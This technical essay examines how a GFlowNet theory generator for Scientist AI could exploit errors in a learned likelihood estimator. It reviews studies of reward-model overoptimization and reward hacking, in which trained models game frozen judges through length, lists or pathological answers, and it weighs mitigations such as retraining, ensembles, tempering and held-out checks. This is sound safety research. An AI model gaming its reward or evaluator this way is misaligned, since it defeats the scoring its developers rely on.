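| GFlowNet theory generator | It samples in proportion to the score | No | Only if developers add this |

A GFlowNet doesn't use the judge's gradient because the reward enters the trajectory balance loss only as a number. The gradient of the loss is 2 × (the bracket) × the gradient of log Z + log F(τ), which doesn't depend on how the reward would change if the theory changed. Theories are also discrete, so a word can't be moved slightly in the direction that raises the score.

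### Search without gradients

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong output, such as a photo of a cat with altered pixels that a classifier labels as a truck. The network is fixed, and the usual way to find the change is to follow the network's gradient. The search is slower without the gradient, because a generator that receives only scores has to try variants to find the ones that score well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token theory has about 5 million variants that differ from it in a single token.

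This protects a theory generator's judge less than one might hope. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling, which uses no gradient and doesn't train the language model, still overoptimizes a reward model.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, provide a cleaner test. They trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a judge trained to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above theirs. Because text is discrete, they used the judge's score as a reward, without its gradient. When they trained the judge first and then froze it, the small model began to exploit it after around 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were quite unlike GPT-5-Chat's. When they kept retraining the judge on the small model's latest answers, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

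In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher language model acts as the judge and scores a student's answers. With one pair of models, the student's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 16.2 points. With another, the student concentrated on a narrow set of pathological answers that the teacher had scored highly. So a fixed judge isn't always exploited, but enough search can exploit one without gradients.

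The kind of error may differ, though. A generator that follows a gradient can find an isolated flaw that no one would hit by chance. One that learns from scores alone is more likely to find flaws that affect many outputs, like a preference for long answers, because it comes across them early and can generalize from them.

### A classifier that trains a sampler

The closest technical parallel to a theory generator with a learned judge comes from variational inference. Huszár (2017), in *Variational Inference using Implicit Distributions*, and Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *Adversarial Variational Bayes*, independently described a method in which a classifier supplies part of a sampler's score. The sampler is a network that takes in data x and random noise and returns a hidden cause z. Training should make its distribution q(z | x) match the posterior, so it maximizes the variational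 lower bound,

E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here the likelihood p(x | z) has a formula, but the KL term doesn't, because no one can compute how probable a given z is under a network driven by noise. A classifier therefore learns to tell the sampler's outputs from draws from the prior. Its best possible log-odds are

T(x, z) = log q(z | x) − log p(z)

and the average of T over the sampler's outputs is the missing KL term. The sampler then trains to raise log p(x | z) − T(x, z), using the classifier's gradient, while the classifier retrains on the sampler's new outputs. This method has all three features of a GAN.

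The method can't work without retraining. Mescheder and colleagues point out that if the estimator T stays fixed, the sampler collapses to a deterministic function, because putting all the probability on the best-scoring z maximizes the expected score. With retraining, and with networks flexible enough to represent any function, the equilibrium is the exact posterior. They can't guarantee that training reaches this equilibrium, but if training converges, it converges to a stationary point of the lower bound.

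Huszár gives conditions under which the alternation should converge like ordinary stochastic gradient descent. One is that the classifier's estimates after each sampler update do not depend on its earlier estimates. In practice, the classifier usually continues from its previous weights, so it may lag behind the sampler. *Kernel Implicit Variational Inference* (2017) notes that the classifier has trouble catching up early in training. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) controls the relative pace explicitly, updating its judge once for every five updates of the music generator during the first 200 steps.

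A GFlowNet that generates theories from left to right doesn't need a classifier for the KL term, since the probability of any theory is the product of its step probabilities. But it lacks the likelihood. Huszár also has a version for this case, in which the classifier compares two kinds of pairs: real data with the sampler's z, and a z from the prior with data simulated from that z.

These labels take no extra work, because whoever makes a pair knows which kind it is. A theory that can simulate data could supply any number of pairs. But the posterior depends on how well a theory fits the observed data. A theory with a log-likelihood of −20 reproduces the observed dataset about once in 485 million simulations, and for a large dataset it practically never will. The estimator therefore has to extrapolate from simulated data to the real dataset, and the labels can't be used to check whether it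 does so correctly.

### Why distant distributions defeat a classifier

Classifiers' difficulty with large ratios limits these methods too. Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that estimating ratios by classification typically works well when the KL divergence between the two distributions is less than about 20 nats. With larger gaps, which they call density chasms, the estimates are often severely inaccurate. In their example, an exponential increase in samples reduced the error only linearly.

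*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains the failure with two bell curves of width 1, centred on m and −m. The true log ratio at x is 2mx. When m is 5, the KL divergence is 50 nats, and 10,000 samples from each curve will almost certainly not overlap, so a classifier can separate them perfectly. Making the classifier steeper then always lowers the training loss slightly, even past the correct slope of 10, so the estimated ratio depends mostly on when training stopped.

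A posterior concentrated on a 100-bit theory is 69 nats from the prior, well inside the range where classifiers fail. Rhodes and colleagues address this by inserting a chain of intermediate distributions, estimating the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiplying the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier is trained on two neighbouring distributions but must score points from the original distributions, which it may not have been trained on. The paper proposes a single classifier that distinguishes many distributions at once.

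Mescheder and colleagues compare the sampler with a nearby distribution of known density instead of with the prior, so the classifier only has to learn the small difference between them. This suits posteriors over a few continuous quantities, where a Gaussian with the right mean and variance is a reasonable choice. It is much less clear which distribution to use for theories written in English.

### Active learning with GFlowNets

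A more direct approach is to compute the true likelihoods of proposed theories and train the estimator on them. However, labelling a theory can require the sum over unstated variables that the estimator was meant to avoid. A GAN's discriminator needs no such calculation, because it is already known which images came from the generator. The labels were also known in an early attempt to train a GFlowNet together with its own reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes this attempt, in which the learned reward was trained on the GFlowNet's samples and modelled handwritten digits, for which real examples exist.

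LawZero's rules seem to allow this kind of retraining. Bengio and colleagues require that the Predictor's training depend only on a fixed dataset and the prior. Retraining on a theory's likelihood on that dataset meets this condition, but retraining on the consequences of answers given to users would not.

Drug discovery has the same problem of expensive labels. Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, use a GFlowNet in a loop with an oracle, which in practice would be a laboratory or a detailed simulation:

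1. Train a proxy, a network that predicts the oracle's score and how uncertain the prediction is, on all the sequences labelled so far.
2. Combine the prediction and the uncertainty into a reward. One option is the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted score.
3. Train the GFlowNet on that reward, using both its own samples and labelled sequences.
4. Sample a batch of new sequences from the GFlowNet.
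5. Have the oracle label the batch, add the results to the dataset, and start again.

In a search for antimicrobial peptides, Jain and colleagues ran ten rounds of 1,000 sequences each. The best 100 sequences had an average score of 0.932 when an ensemble of networks estimated the uncertainty, and 0.909 with a single network and no uncertainty estimate. DynaPPO, a reward-maximizing method, reached 0.938, but its sequences were only about half as diverse.

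Their other two tasks allowed just one round, so the proxy was never retrained on the sequences the GFlowNet proposed. One task was to find DNA sequences of eight letters that bind strongly to a protein. The proxy was trained on labels for the lower-scoring half of all 65,536 sequences, and the GFlowNet scored 0.84, the best of any method. The other was to design a fluorescent protein of 237 amino acids, starting from 5,000 labelled variants of a single protein. The GFlowNet and DynaPPO both scored 0.05, while COMs, a method that makes cautious changes to known sequences, scored 0.831. Jain and colleagues explain that a proxy trained on such a biased sample can have "spurious modes", high-scoring regions that don't exist in the true reward. They also found the results sensitive to how the proxy was initialized.

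This is the most direct evidence so far that a GFlowNet can exploit a learned reward. Sampling in proportion to the score gave no visible protection, since the GFlowNet did as badly as the maximizer. A theory generator resembles the protein task more than the DNA task, because its estimator will have labels for only a tiny fraction of possible theories. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiment measured the average score of the best sequences found rather than how closely the samples matched the true distribution.

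The loop's reward would also need to change for a theory generator. Jain and colleagues deliberately add a bonus for sequences whose predicted scores are uncertain, which helps the estimator improve quickly. But adding an uncertainty of 4 nats to a theory's log-likelihood would multiply its posterior weight by about 55. Developers could use the bonus when choosing theories to label, then train the final generator without it.

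Labels for theories could at least be less noisy than laboratory ones. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) mention in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that measurements of the same molecule's binding strength can differ by orders of magnitude.

### Repeated retraining of reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much repeated retraining helps language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large gold model in place of people, which in this case had 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. They then trained a small reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on the labels and trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

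Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances under every method of combining labels that Wolf and colleagues compared. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best, and clearly better than using only the latest ones. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. In every round, the distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores diverged again as the language model moved far from its starting point.

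Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, it failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to the model's outputs having become too uniform. A theory generator that has collapsed onto a few overrated theories might also need to be restarted from the original model, even after the estimator has learned those theories' true scores.

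Old labels matter because a judge retrained only on the latest answers can become less reliable on earlier kinds. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, which extends Chi and colleagues' method, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) describe a model that shifts from hallucinated answers to unhelpful refusals. The judge's training data then no longer includes hallucinations, so its scores for them can drift, and the model may return to them. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues drew half of each of the judge's training batches from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. In one run of 748 updates, the number of times the judge did worse than chance on new answers fell from six to one. Across two language models and three evaluators, average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points.

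Keeping old examples causes a problem in their setting that it wouldn't cause for theories. Ma and colleagues prove that the best judge's score is the log of the ratio between the teacher's probability for an answer and the probability of that answer among the examples from the student. Suppose the teacher gives good answers 80% of the time and the student 20%. Good answers should then score 2.8 nats above bad ones, but once the student matches the teacher, the two should score the same. Because the correct score changes as the student improves, old examples bias the judge toward outdated scores. A theory's likelihood on a fixed dataset doesn't depend on the generator, so its label stays correct as the generator changes.

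### When the loop converges

Retraining the estimator on proposed theories should be less prone to cycling than training a GAN. If developers keep every label and the estimator reproduces them accurately, the generator can't exploit the same theory twice. Cycling could still occur if developers discard labels, or if the network is too small to fit them all, so that correcting one theory's score makes another's wrong. If the number of possible theories is finite and the estimator continues to reproduce every label, the loop must eventually stop finding new errors, but this could take an impractical number of labels.

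In the earlier example, one right theory has a million rivals that trail it by 20 nats, and independent score errors of 4 nats give the rivals about 86% of the probability in total. If each label corrects only the theory it belongs to, and the loop always finds the most overrated theories first, the rivals still have half the probability after about 1,300 labels. They have 22% after 10,000 labels, the total in Jain and colleagues' peptide search, and getting them down to 5% takes about 53,000. Progress is slow because correcting the worst errors leaves many more moderate ones, which the generator then exploits.

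Real estimators generalize, so a single label can correct the scores of many theories at once. If a quoted phrase inflates the scores of thousands of theories, a few labelled examples may teach the estimator to ignore it. The loop should therefore work well for errors that many theories share and poorly for errors particular to each theory. Wolf and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the early gains were large and the remaining errors were hard to remove, but they didn't test this explanation.

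Another option is to keep learned scores out of the generator's loss. In *Beyond the Proxy*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that querying a proxy about unfamiliar objects passes the proxy's errors into what the GFlowNet learns. They use learned scores only to remove unpromising building steps and to choose which paths to train on, and they train the GFlowNet on true rewards from a fixed dataset. They prove that the target distribution keeps the correct proportions among the objects that can still be built. Its total variation distance from the original target (the largest change in any event's probability) equals the removed objects' share of the total reward.

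The same calculation applies to a retraining loop that has settled. Suppose labels have made the scores exact for a set S of theories, and the generator almost never proposes anything outside S. The generator's distribution is then the true posterior restricted to S, and its error is the posterior probability of the theories outside S, which the loop does not measure.

Suppose the estimator scores B and C correctly but underrates A by 20 nats. The generator then proposes A about once in 90 million samples, so A will probably never get a label. Every theory the developers check has the right score, but the generator is missing a theory that should get 84% of the probability. Developers tend to find overrated theories because the generator proposes them often, but they will miss underrated ones unless something else leads the generator to them, such as a bonus for uncertainty or similarity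 to a labeled theory.

A GAN is less exposed to this problem because its discriminator is trained on real images throughout, whether or not the generator can produce anything like them. Huszár points out that inference has no equivalent of these real images, since nobody has samples from the true posterior.

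## Limiting exploitation through caution, tempering and the prior

Correcting scores with labels may be too expensive for most theories. Developers can also leave the scores alone and change the distribution that they train the generator to match. The simplest change subtracts a penalty c(h) from each estimated log-likelihood, so that the generator samples from

q(h) ∝ p(h) × e^(ε(h) − c(h))

where p(h) is the true posterior and ε(h) the score error. The penalty helps if it is large for overrated theories and small for the rest. If it is the same for every theory, it cancels. If it varies without any relation to the errors, it adds its own variance to theirs and tends to move the generator further from the true posterior.

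### Averaging over uncertainty, or penalizing it

Some estimators give a range for each log-likelihood. Scientists with slow simulations often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean m and a variance v for the log-likelihood at settings nobody has simulated. Averaging the likelihood over this range gives e^(m + v/2), so of two theories with the same m, the one with the less certain estimate gets more weight. *Propagating Surrogate Uncertainty in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026) gives the example of two points with standard deviations of 2 and 4 nats. Averaging favours the less certain one by a factor of about 400.

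*Parallel Gaussian process surrogate Bayesian inference with noisy likelihood evaluations* (Järvenpää et al., 2019) shows that the right rule depends on how one measures the error in a theory's weight. The averaged likelihood minimizes the expected squared error. The median, e^m, minimizes the expected absolute error and ignores the uncertainty. Other quantiles have the form e^(m + qs), where s is the standard deviation and q is negative below the median, so a low quantile penalizes uncertainty. Stuart and Teckentrup prove error bounds showing that the posterior based on m and the one based on the averaged likelihood both approach the true posterior as the approximation improves. These bounds don't settle which to use when the errors are large.

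Penalizing the standard deviation also has a worst-case justification. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives cautious scores by assuming the least favourable distribution within some KL divergence of the estimated one. If the estimated distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation s and the limit is δ nats, this lowers the mean by s × √(2δ). Subtracting one standard deviation therefore gives the lowest mean of any distribution within half a nat of the estimate.

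Roberts and colleagues prefer to average after normalizing. Their method repeatedly draws a possible version of the whole log-likelihood function and computes the posterior under it, then averages these posteriors. A theory's probability under any one version is at most 100%, so a few extreme versions can't dominate the average.

The rules give very different answers for theory C. Suppose the estimator scores A and B exactly, and its estimate for C has the correct mean but a standard deviation of 4 nats.

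| Rule | Probability of C |
|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood, m | 0.03% |
| Averaged likelihood, m + v/2 | 51% |
| Average of normalized posteriors | 3.5% |
| One standard deviation below the mean, m − s | 0.0006% |

Averaging the likelihood has the same effect here as an 8-nat score error. The result would be correct on average across many theories whose true log-likelihoods were scattered around their estimates in this way, but it can be far off for any one theory. With s = 4, the averaged likelihood is higher than the true one 98% of the time, and half of it comes from values more than 16 nats above m, which occur about once in 32,000 cases. If the estimates are instead scattered around the true values, as with random noise, the estimated likelihood is already too high on average, and subtracting v/2 corrects it. Developers therefore need to know which kind of error they have before they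 can decide whether to add or subtract v/2.

Roberts and colleagues tested three of the rules on a small ecosystem model with two unknown parameters, in 100 runs with different data. They fitted a Gaussian process to the log-posterior using 4, 8 or 16 simulations. The averaged likelihood tended to concentrate wherever the Gaussian process was least certain. Even with 16 simulations, the credible regions from the averaged likelihood covered none of the true posterior in the median run. The average of normalized posteriors was better calibrated, though still overconfident.

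Roberts and colleagues greatly improved all three rules with a small change. They capped every predicted log-posterior at the known maximum for this problem, which is the value for an exact fit to the data. Both averaging rules were then well calibrated on average. The cap worked because it was tight, as the true parameters typically score only about 6 nats below it. The upper limit of zero that applies to discrete data in general is usually far too loose to help.

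Predicting the observations instead of their log-likelihood also helps. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026), a review by the same researchers, explains that uncertainty then just widens the predictions. If the estimator has no information about any of the theories, the posterior returns to the prior instead of concentrating on the least understood theory.

These adjustments have no effect when the estimator is equally uncertain about every theory. In the earlier example of a million rivals that each trail the right theory by 20 nats, every score had a standard deviation of 4 nats. Subtracting a multiple of that standard deviation lowers every score by the same amount, so the rivals' combined share of the posterior stays at 86%.

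### Ensembles

Neural networks usually give a single score, so developers often train several networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k of such an ensemble:

mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst case: the lowest of R₁ to R_k

uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance

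Suppose one of five networks overrates C by 12 nats and the other four are exact. Averaging their likelihoods would give C 92% of the probability, and averaging their posteriors would give it 20%. Using the mean log-likelihood would give it 0.4%, and using the worst case would give the correct 0.03%. The uncertainty-weighted rule overcorrects with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues, giving C a probability of about one in 26 million. A variance penalty grows with the square of the disagreement, so a value of λ that suits reward models could be far too harsh for log-likelihoods in nats.

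Coste and colleagues used five reward models per ensemble, all trained on the same data with different random seeds, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They reversed a quarter of the labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimization did not occur with the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did occur with the mean when the labels were noisy.

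Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimization, and it lowered performance significantly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had made no measurable difference to the gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch and turned each one into five reward models, 25 in all. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on both preference tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and assisting users, two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half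 the time.

Ensembles worked best when their members were pretrained separately. When the largest reward models picked the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single model. Combining the members' scores with a more cautious rule than the mean made little difference.

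Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all members of the ensemble shared. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data, but about half of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

### Why shared errors stay hidden

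For a theory h, the score error of network i is g(h) + dᵢ(h), where g is the part all the networks share and dᵢ is the part specific to network i. The networks' disagreement depends only on the dᵢ, because g cancels when their scores are subtracted. The mean, the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score all contain g in full. If every network overrates a theory by 8 nats, they all agree and the penalty for disagreement is zero.

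Partly shared errors limit the benefit of adding networks. If each network's errors have variance σ² and any two networks have a correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If errors are Gaussian across many theories, this variance also equals the amount by which the estimator overrates sampled theories relative to typical ones. For σ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, it falls from 9 nats with one network to 5.4 with five, but can't fall below 4.5 however many networks are added. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about correlated judges, which add votes without adding a matching amount of information. It also cites a finding by Gleave and Irving that choosing examples to label by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, so disagreement may not help developers identify the theories that most need labels.

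Shared errors are probably most common for unfamiliar theories, and optimization moves outputs toward them. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from their training data, where all the networks may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Disagreement can be informative when the networks learn from the outputs they generate. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble to design molecules and measures the correlation between the ensemble's variance and its squared error against the true scores. It reports well-calibrated uncertainty. Even for a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the correlation couldn't exceed 0.58, because a single squared error is a noisy estimate of the variance. A cautious rule will therefore penalize many accurate scores and miss some inaccurate ones even under good conditions.

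### Caution about unfamiliar outputs

A different kind of penalty measures unfamiliarity directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a method that rewards reinforcement learning agents for exploring situations where a prediction network makes large errors. It instead uses large prediction errors to lower an answer's estimated reward in best-of-n sampling. This can penalize an answer that every judge overrates, if the answer looks unusual. The method works when the prediction network builds on features from a pretrained model. For theories, the penalty would miss a familiar phrase that inflates the score, such as a line quoted from the data.

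*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also applies the worst-case rule, but to training without a separate reward model. It trains several language models on parts of the preference data and uses the lowest of their implicit scores. Before taking the minimum, it shifts each model's scores using the data that model didn't train on. This kind of adjustment is needed because preference scores have no natural zero, so a model that scored everything low would otherwise always supply the minimum. Classifiers that estimate likelihood ratios could have the same problem if their outputs differ by a constant.

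Caution in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data increased reward hacking when reasoning models later trained on their own outputs. The later stage maximized an ensemble's mean score, and the models quickly found answers that some of the ensemble's members scored too highly. A theory generator that starts from a cautious distribution would likewise need to keep the penalty in its reward throughout training.

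Conservative objective models (COMs), which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021 for designing things like proteins from a fixed dataset, put the caution into the score network itself. Its training loss is

squared error on labelled designs + α × (average score of designs found by search − average score of labelled designs)

In COMs, a search finds designs that the network scores highly, and the second term of the loss lowers those scores. A theory generator's own samples could replace the search. In effect, c(h) would then be the reduction in score that this training produces, and it can remove an error that a whole ensemble would share. But the search also finds accurately scored theories, and the loss lowers their scores too unless a label keeps them high. Despite this drawback, COMs did far better than the GFlowNet in the fluorescent protein task, because small changes to known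 proteins were enough.

### Training without a learned reward

Trajectory-Distilled GFlowNet, a method by Chen and colleagues, keeps learned scores out of the training loss and so removes ε(h) from the target altogether. It needs a dataset of finished objects with their true rewards and the steps that built them. It first resamples the building sequences in proportion to their rewards, so that good objects appear more often. A classifier then learns to distinguish steps in this resampled data from the steps of a network that imitates them, and its log-odds give each step a score. The method removes steps that score far below average. Finally, it picks recorded objects in proportion to their true rewards, traces likely building paths backwards from them, and trains the GFlowNet on those paths.

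Chen and colleagues first tested this on a grid of 4,096 cells with 16 reward peaks. Using 1,500 recorded sequences, their method found all the peaks within 5,000 state visits, about six times as efficiently as the alternatives. It also found all 16 when trained on a poor dataset that covered only six of them.

The molecule experiment compared it with a GFlowNet trained on a learned proxy. Both started from the same 1,500 sequences. Each trained network generated 5,000 molecules, which the true scorer ranked.

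| Method | Average of best 10 | Average of best 1,000 | Sequences used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7.420 | 5.757 | – |
| CQL | 7.069 | 5.401 | 8,030 |
| GFlowNet with learned proxy | 7.625 | 6.636 | 437,350 |
| Trajectory-Distilled GFlowNet | 7.733 | 6.810 | 27,490 |
| GFlowNet with true scorer | 7.718 | 6.801 | 441,410 |

The method matched a GFlowNet that had unlimited access to the true scorer. It also beat the proxy-trained GFlowNet in both reward and diversity when designing antimicrobial peptides. CQL, a reinforcement learning method that lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, produced worse molecules than the best ones already in the dataset.

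The learned proxy did fairly little harm to the molecule results, so they are weaker evidence of exploitation than the protein results. Leaving out the estimator also doesn't make the probabilities of unlabelled theories correct, because they depend on how the generator generalizes from the labelled ones, and no score corrects it if it generalizes badly. The method also needs a varied set of theories with known likelihoods, and these likelihoods are hardest to get for the broad theories that Scientist AI is meant to consider.

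### Tempering

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between zero and one. The target becomes

q(h) ∝ prior(h) × L(h)^η × e^(η × ε(h))

where L is the true likelihood. Statisticians use this when every available model is somewhat wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen showed that ordinary Bayesian regression can settle on poor predictors when its assumption about noise is false, and that a suitable η below one can repair it. Miller and Dunson started from a different idea, that the data only need to be close to what a model predicts. For a large class of models this leads to approximately η = α/(α + n), where n is the number of observations and α sets the tolerance. However large n becomes, the evidence then never counts for more than α observations.

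This stops a persistent error from growing with the data. Suppose α = 100 in the earlier example, where the estimator overrates C by 0.008 nats per observation.

| Observations | Tempered? | Probability of C, correct scores | Probability of C, overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 0.03% | 51% |
| 1,000 | Yes | 6.2% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 | No | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | Yes | 6.0% | 12.3% |

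With tempering, the error only doubles C's probability, at either amount of data. But tempering shrinks true differences by the same factor as false ones, so C's probability is still about 6% even when its scores are correct and 10,000 observations are strong evidence against it. Tempering also doesn't change which theory has the higher likelihood score. When the estimator overrates C, C still scores higher than A, and A remains more probable only because of its larger prior.

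This would be a major drawback for Scientist AI, because more data would no longer sharpen its answers beyond a fixed limit. The approach makes most sense when developers have measured the typical error per observation and can choose α so that differences of that size have little effect.

### What a length penalty can stop

Each extra bit of description lowers the log of the prior by 0.693 nats, so an 8-nat overestimate offsets 8/0.693, or about 11.5, extra bits. If a theory is a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, all equally likely, each token adds 15.6 bits, so one extra token would be enough to cancel the error.

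A theory can exploit many of the estimator's errors without getting longer. It might replace a word with another of equal length that raises the estimated likelihood, and the prior would give both versions the same probability. A length penalty stops only exploits that need longer wording, and given enough data, the gain in estimated likelihood from a persistent error will outweigh that penalty.

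The prior is a much better defence against luck. With an unbiased Monte Carlo estimator, the chance of overrating a theory by at least b + log(1/prior) nats is at most e⁻ᵇ times the prior. The priors sum to one, so the chance that this happens to at least one theory is at most e⁻ᵇ. Suppose the right theory is 100 bits long, or 69 nats, and is scored exactly. Then, taking b = 3, there is at least a 95% probability that no rival that fits the data more than 72 nats worse can outscore it, however many rivals there are. No such bound holds for a neural network's systematic errors.

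The choice of language also determines which theories count as short. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio expects known human theories to have an advantage because a description can cite a paper or an encyclopedia entry instead of spelling the theory out. Picking one paper out of 100 million takes about 27 bits. If a new theory takes 1,000 bits to write out, it starts 674 nats behind the cited one, and if it fits each observation 0.01 nats better, it needs about 67,000 observations to catch up. New theories that build on existing concepts would be shorter and start closer. Citations would also shorten some exploits, because a theory could cite a long passage that inflates its score rather than write it out.

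### The cost to new theories

Caution about unfamiliar theories also suppresses new theories that are true. If A is the unfamiliar theory and its estimated log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 4 nats, subtracting two standard deviations has the same effect as underestimating it by 8 nats, and B gets 99.6% of the probability. Roberts and colleagues describe this problem for a rule that uses the most probable value of the likelihood, which is e^(m − v) when the log-likelihood is Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The rule suppresses uncertain regions, some of which may contain much of the true posterior.

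Bengio considers missing a true theory much more dangerous than including a false one. A theory that wrongly predicts harm would only make the system too cautious, whereas a missing theory could leave it confident that a harmful action is safe. He also expects false theories to be easier to remove, because once the generator proposes them, training can check them against the data. But this check is unreliable if it uses the same estimator that overrated the theory. His argument still counts against strong penalties on uncertainty, which suppress overrated theories but may also hide true ones.

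He suggests making sure that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that humans have also missed. This would protect known theories from a penalty on unfamiliarity, but it would not protect the discoveries that a Scientist AI is supposed to make.

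## Checking theories with held-out data and an independent score

Researchers routinely test results on data kept out of training. A generated theory may fit the observed data partly by chance and predict new data less well, or the likelihood estimator may overrate it. Testing the theory on held-out data reveals a chance fit, but not the estimator's error if the same estimator scores the theory again.

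For example, theory C fits each observation 0.006 nats worse than A, but the estimator overestimates C's log-likelihood by 0.008 nats per observation. If developers collect 1,000 new observations and use the same estimator, it will probably make the same error and put C about 2 nats ahead of A. An exact calculation on the original 1,000 observations would put C 6 nats behind.

| | Same estimator | Independent estimator |
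|---|---|---|
| Same data | Detects only random noise in the scores | Detects errors that the two estimators don't share |
| New data | Detects a chance fit to the original data | Detects a chance fit and errors that the two don't share |

The prior protects against most chance fits. A theory that lists the results of 100 coin flips gains 69 nats of log-likelihood, but the list takes 100 bits, which lowers the log prior by the same 69 nats. The prior does not protect against score errors in this way, so a theory generator mainly needs the checks in the right-hand column.

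Two networks that differ only in their random seed probably share many errors, so they are less independent than a network and an exact calculation, which share none. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a 2025 perspective on drug design, recommends cross-checking with a different kind of method. A docking program estimates how well a molecule fits a protein, and a generator can inflate the score by adding long flexible chains that touch more of the protein. A second docking program might also score these molecules too highly, so the perspective suggests using slower physical simulations.

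### Control models in molecule design

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) optimized molecules against one learned model and tracked how other models scored them. They used three datasets, each recording which of 667 to 842 molecules act on a particular protein. Between 40 and 140 molecules in each dataset were active. They split each dataset in half and trained three random forests, classifiers in which many decision trees vote. They trained the optimization model on the first half, a model control on the same half with a different random seed, and a data control on the other half. They then used three search methods to try to raise the optimization model's score, running each method ten times per dataset.

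The optimization score rose well above both control scores, which sometimes fell. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, reports that the gap was larger for the data control than for the model control. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases in one model and its training data. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

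Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but questioned the explanation. Before training any models, they set aside a tenth of each dataset and added close chemical variants of those molecules to the held-out set. The models' scores differed on these molecules too, although no search had produced them. Among the highest-scoring ones, the optimization and data control scores differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one protein, EGFR, the best held-out molecules had optimization scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2.

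Langevin and colleagues then worked out which control scores to expect if generated molecules behaved like held-out molecules with the same optimization score. The actual control scores never fell below the 95% range. They also started searches from held-out molecules in two tasks where the three models agreed on those molecules, and the large gap disappeared. They don't claim that this rules out exploitation. Even in these two tasks, some generated molecules were chemically implausible, such as those with long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, so agreement between models did not guarantee sensible designs.

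The two studies are easier to reconcile if exploitation includes ordinary selection for errors that happen to raise the score. Anyone who picks the highest-scoring molecules will pick some whose scores are too high, whether the molecules come from a search or from a held-out set. This effect, the regressional form of Goodhart's law, could explain the whole gap that Renz and colleagues saw. The reanalysis is evidence against the extremal form, in which optimization reaches unfamiliar outputs with unusually large errors, but regressional errors alone are enough to distort a posterior.

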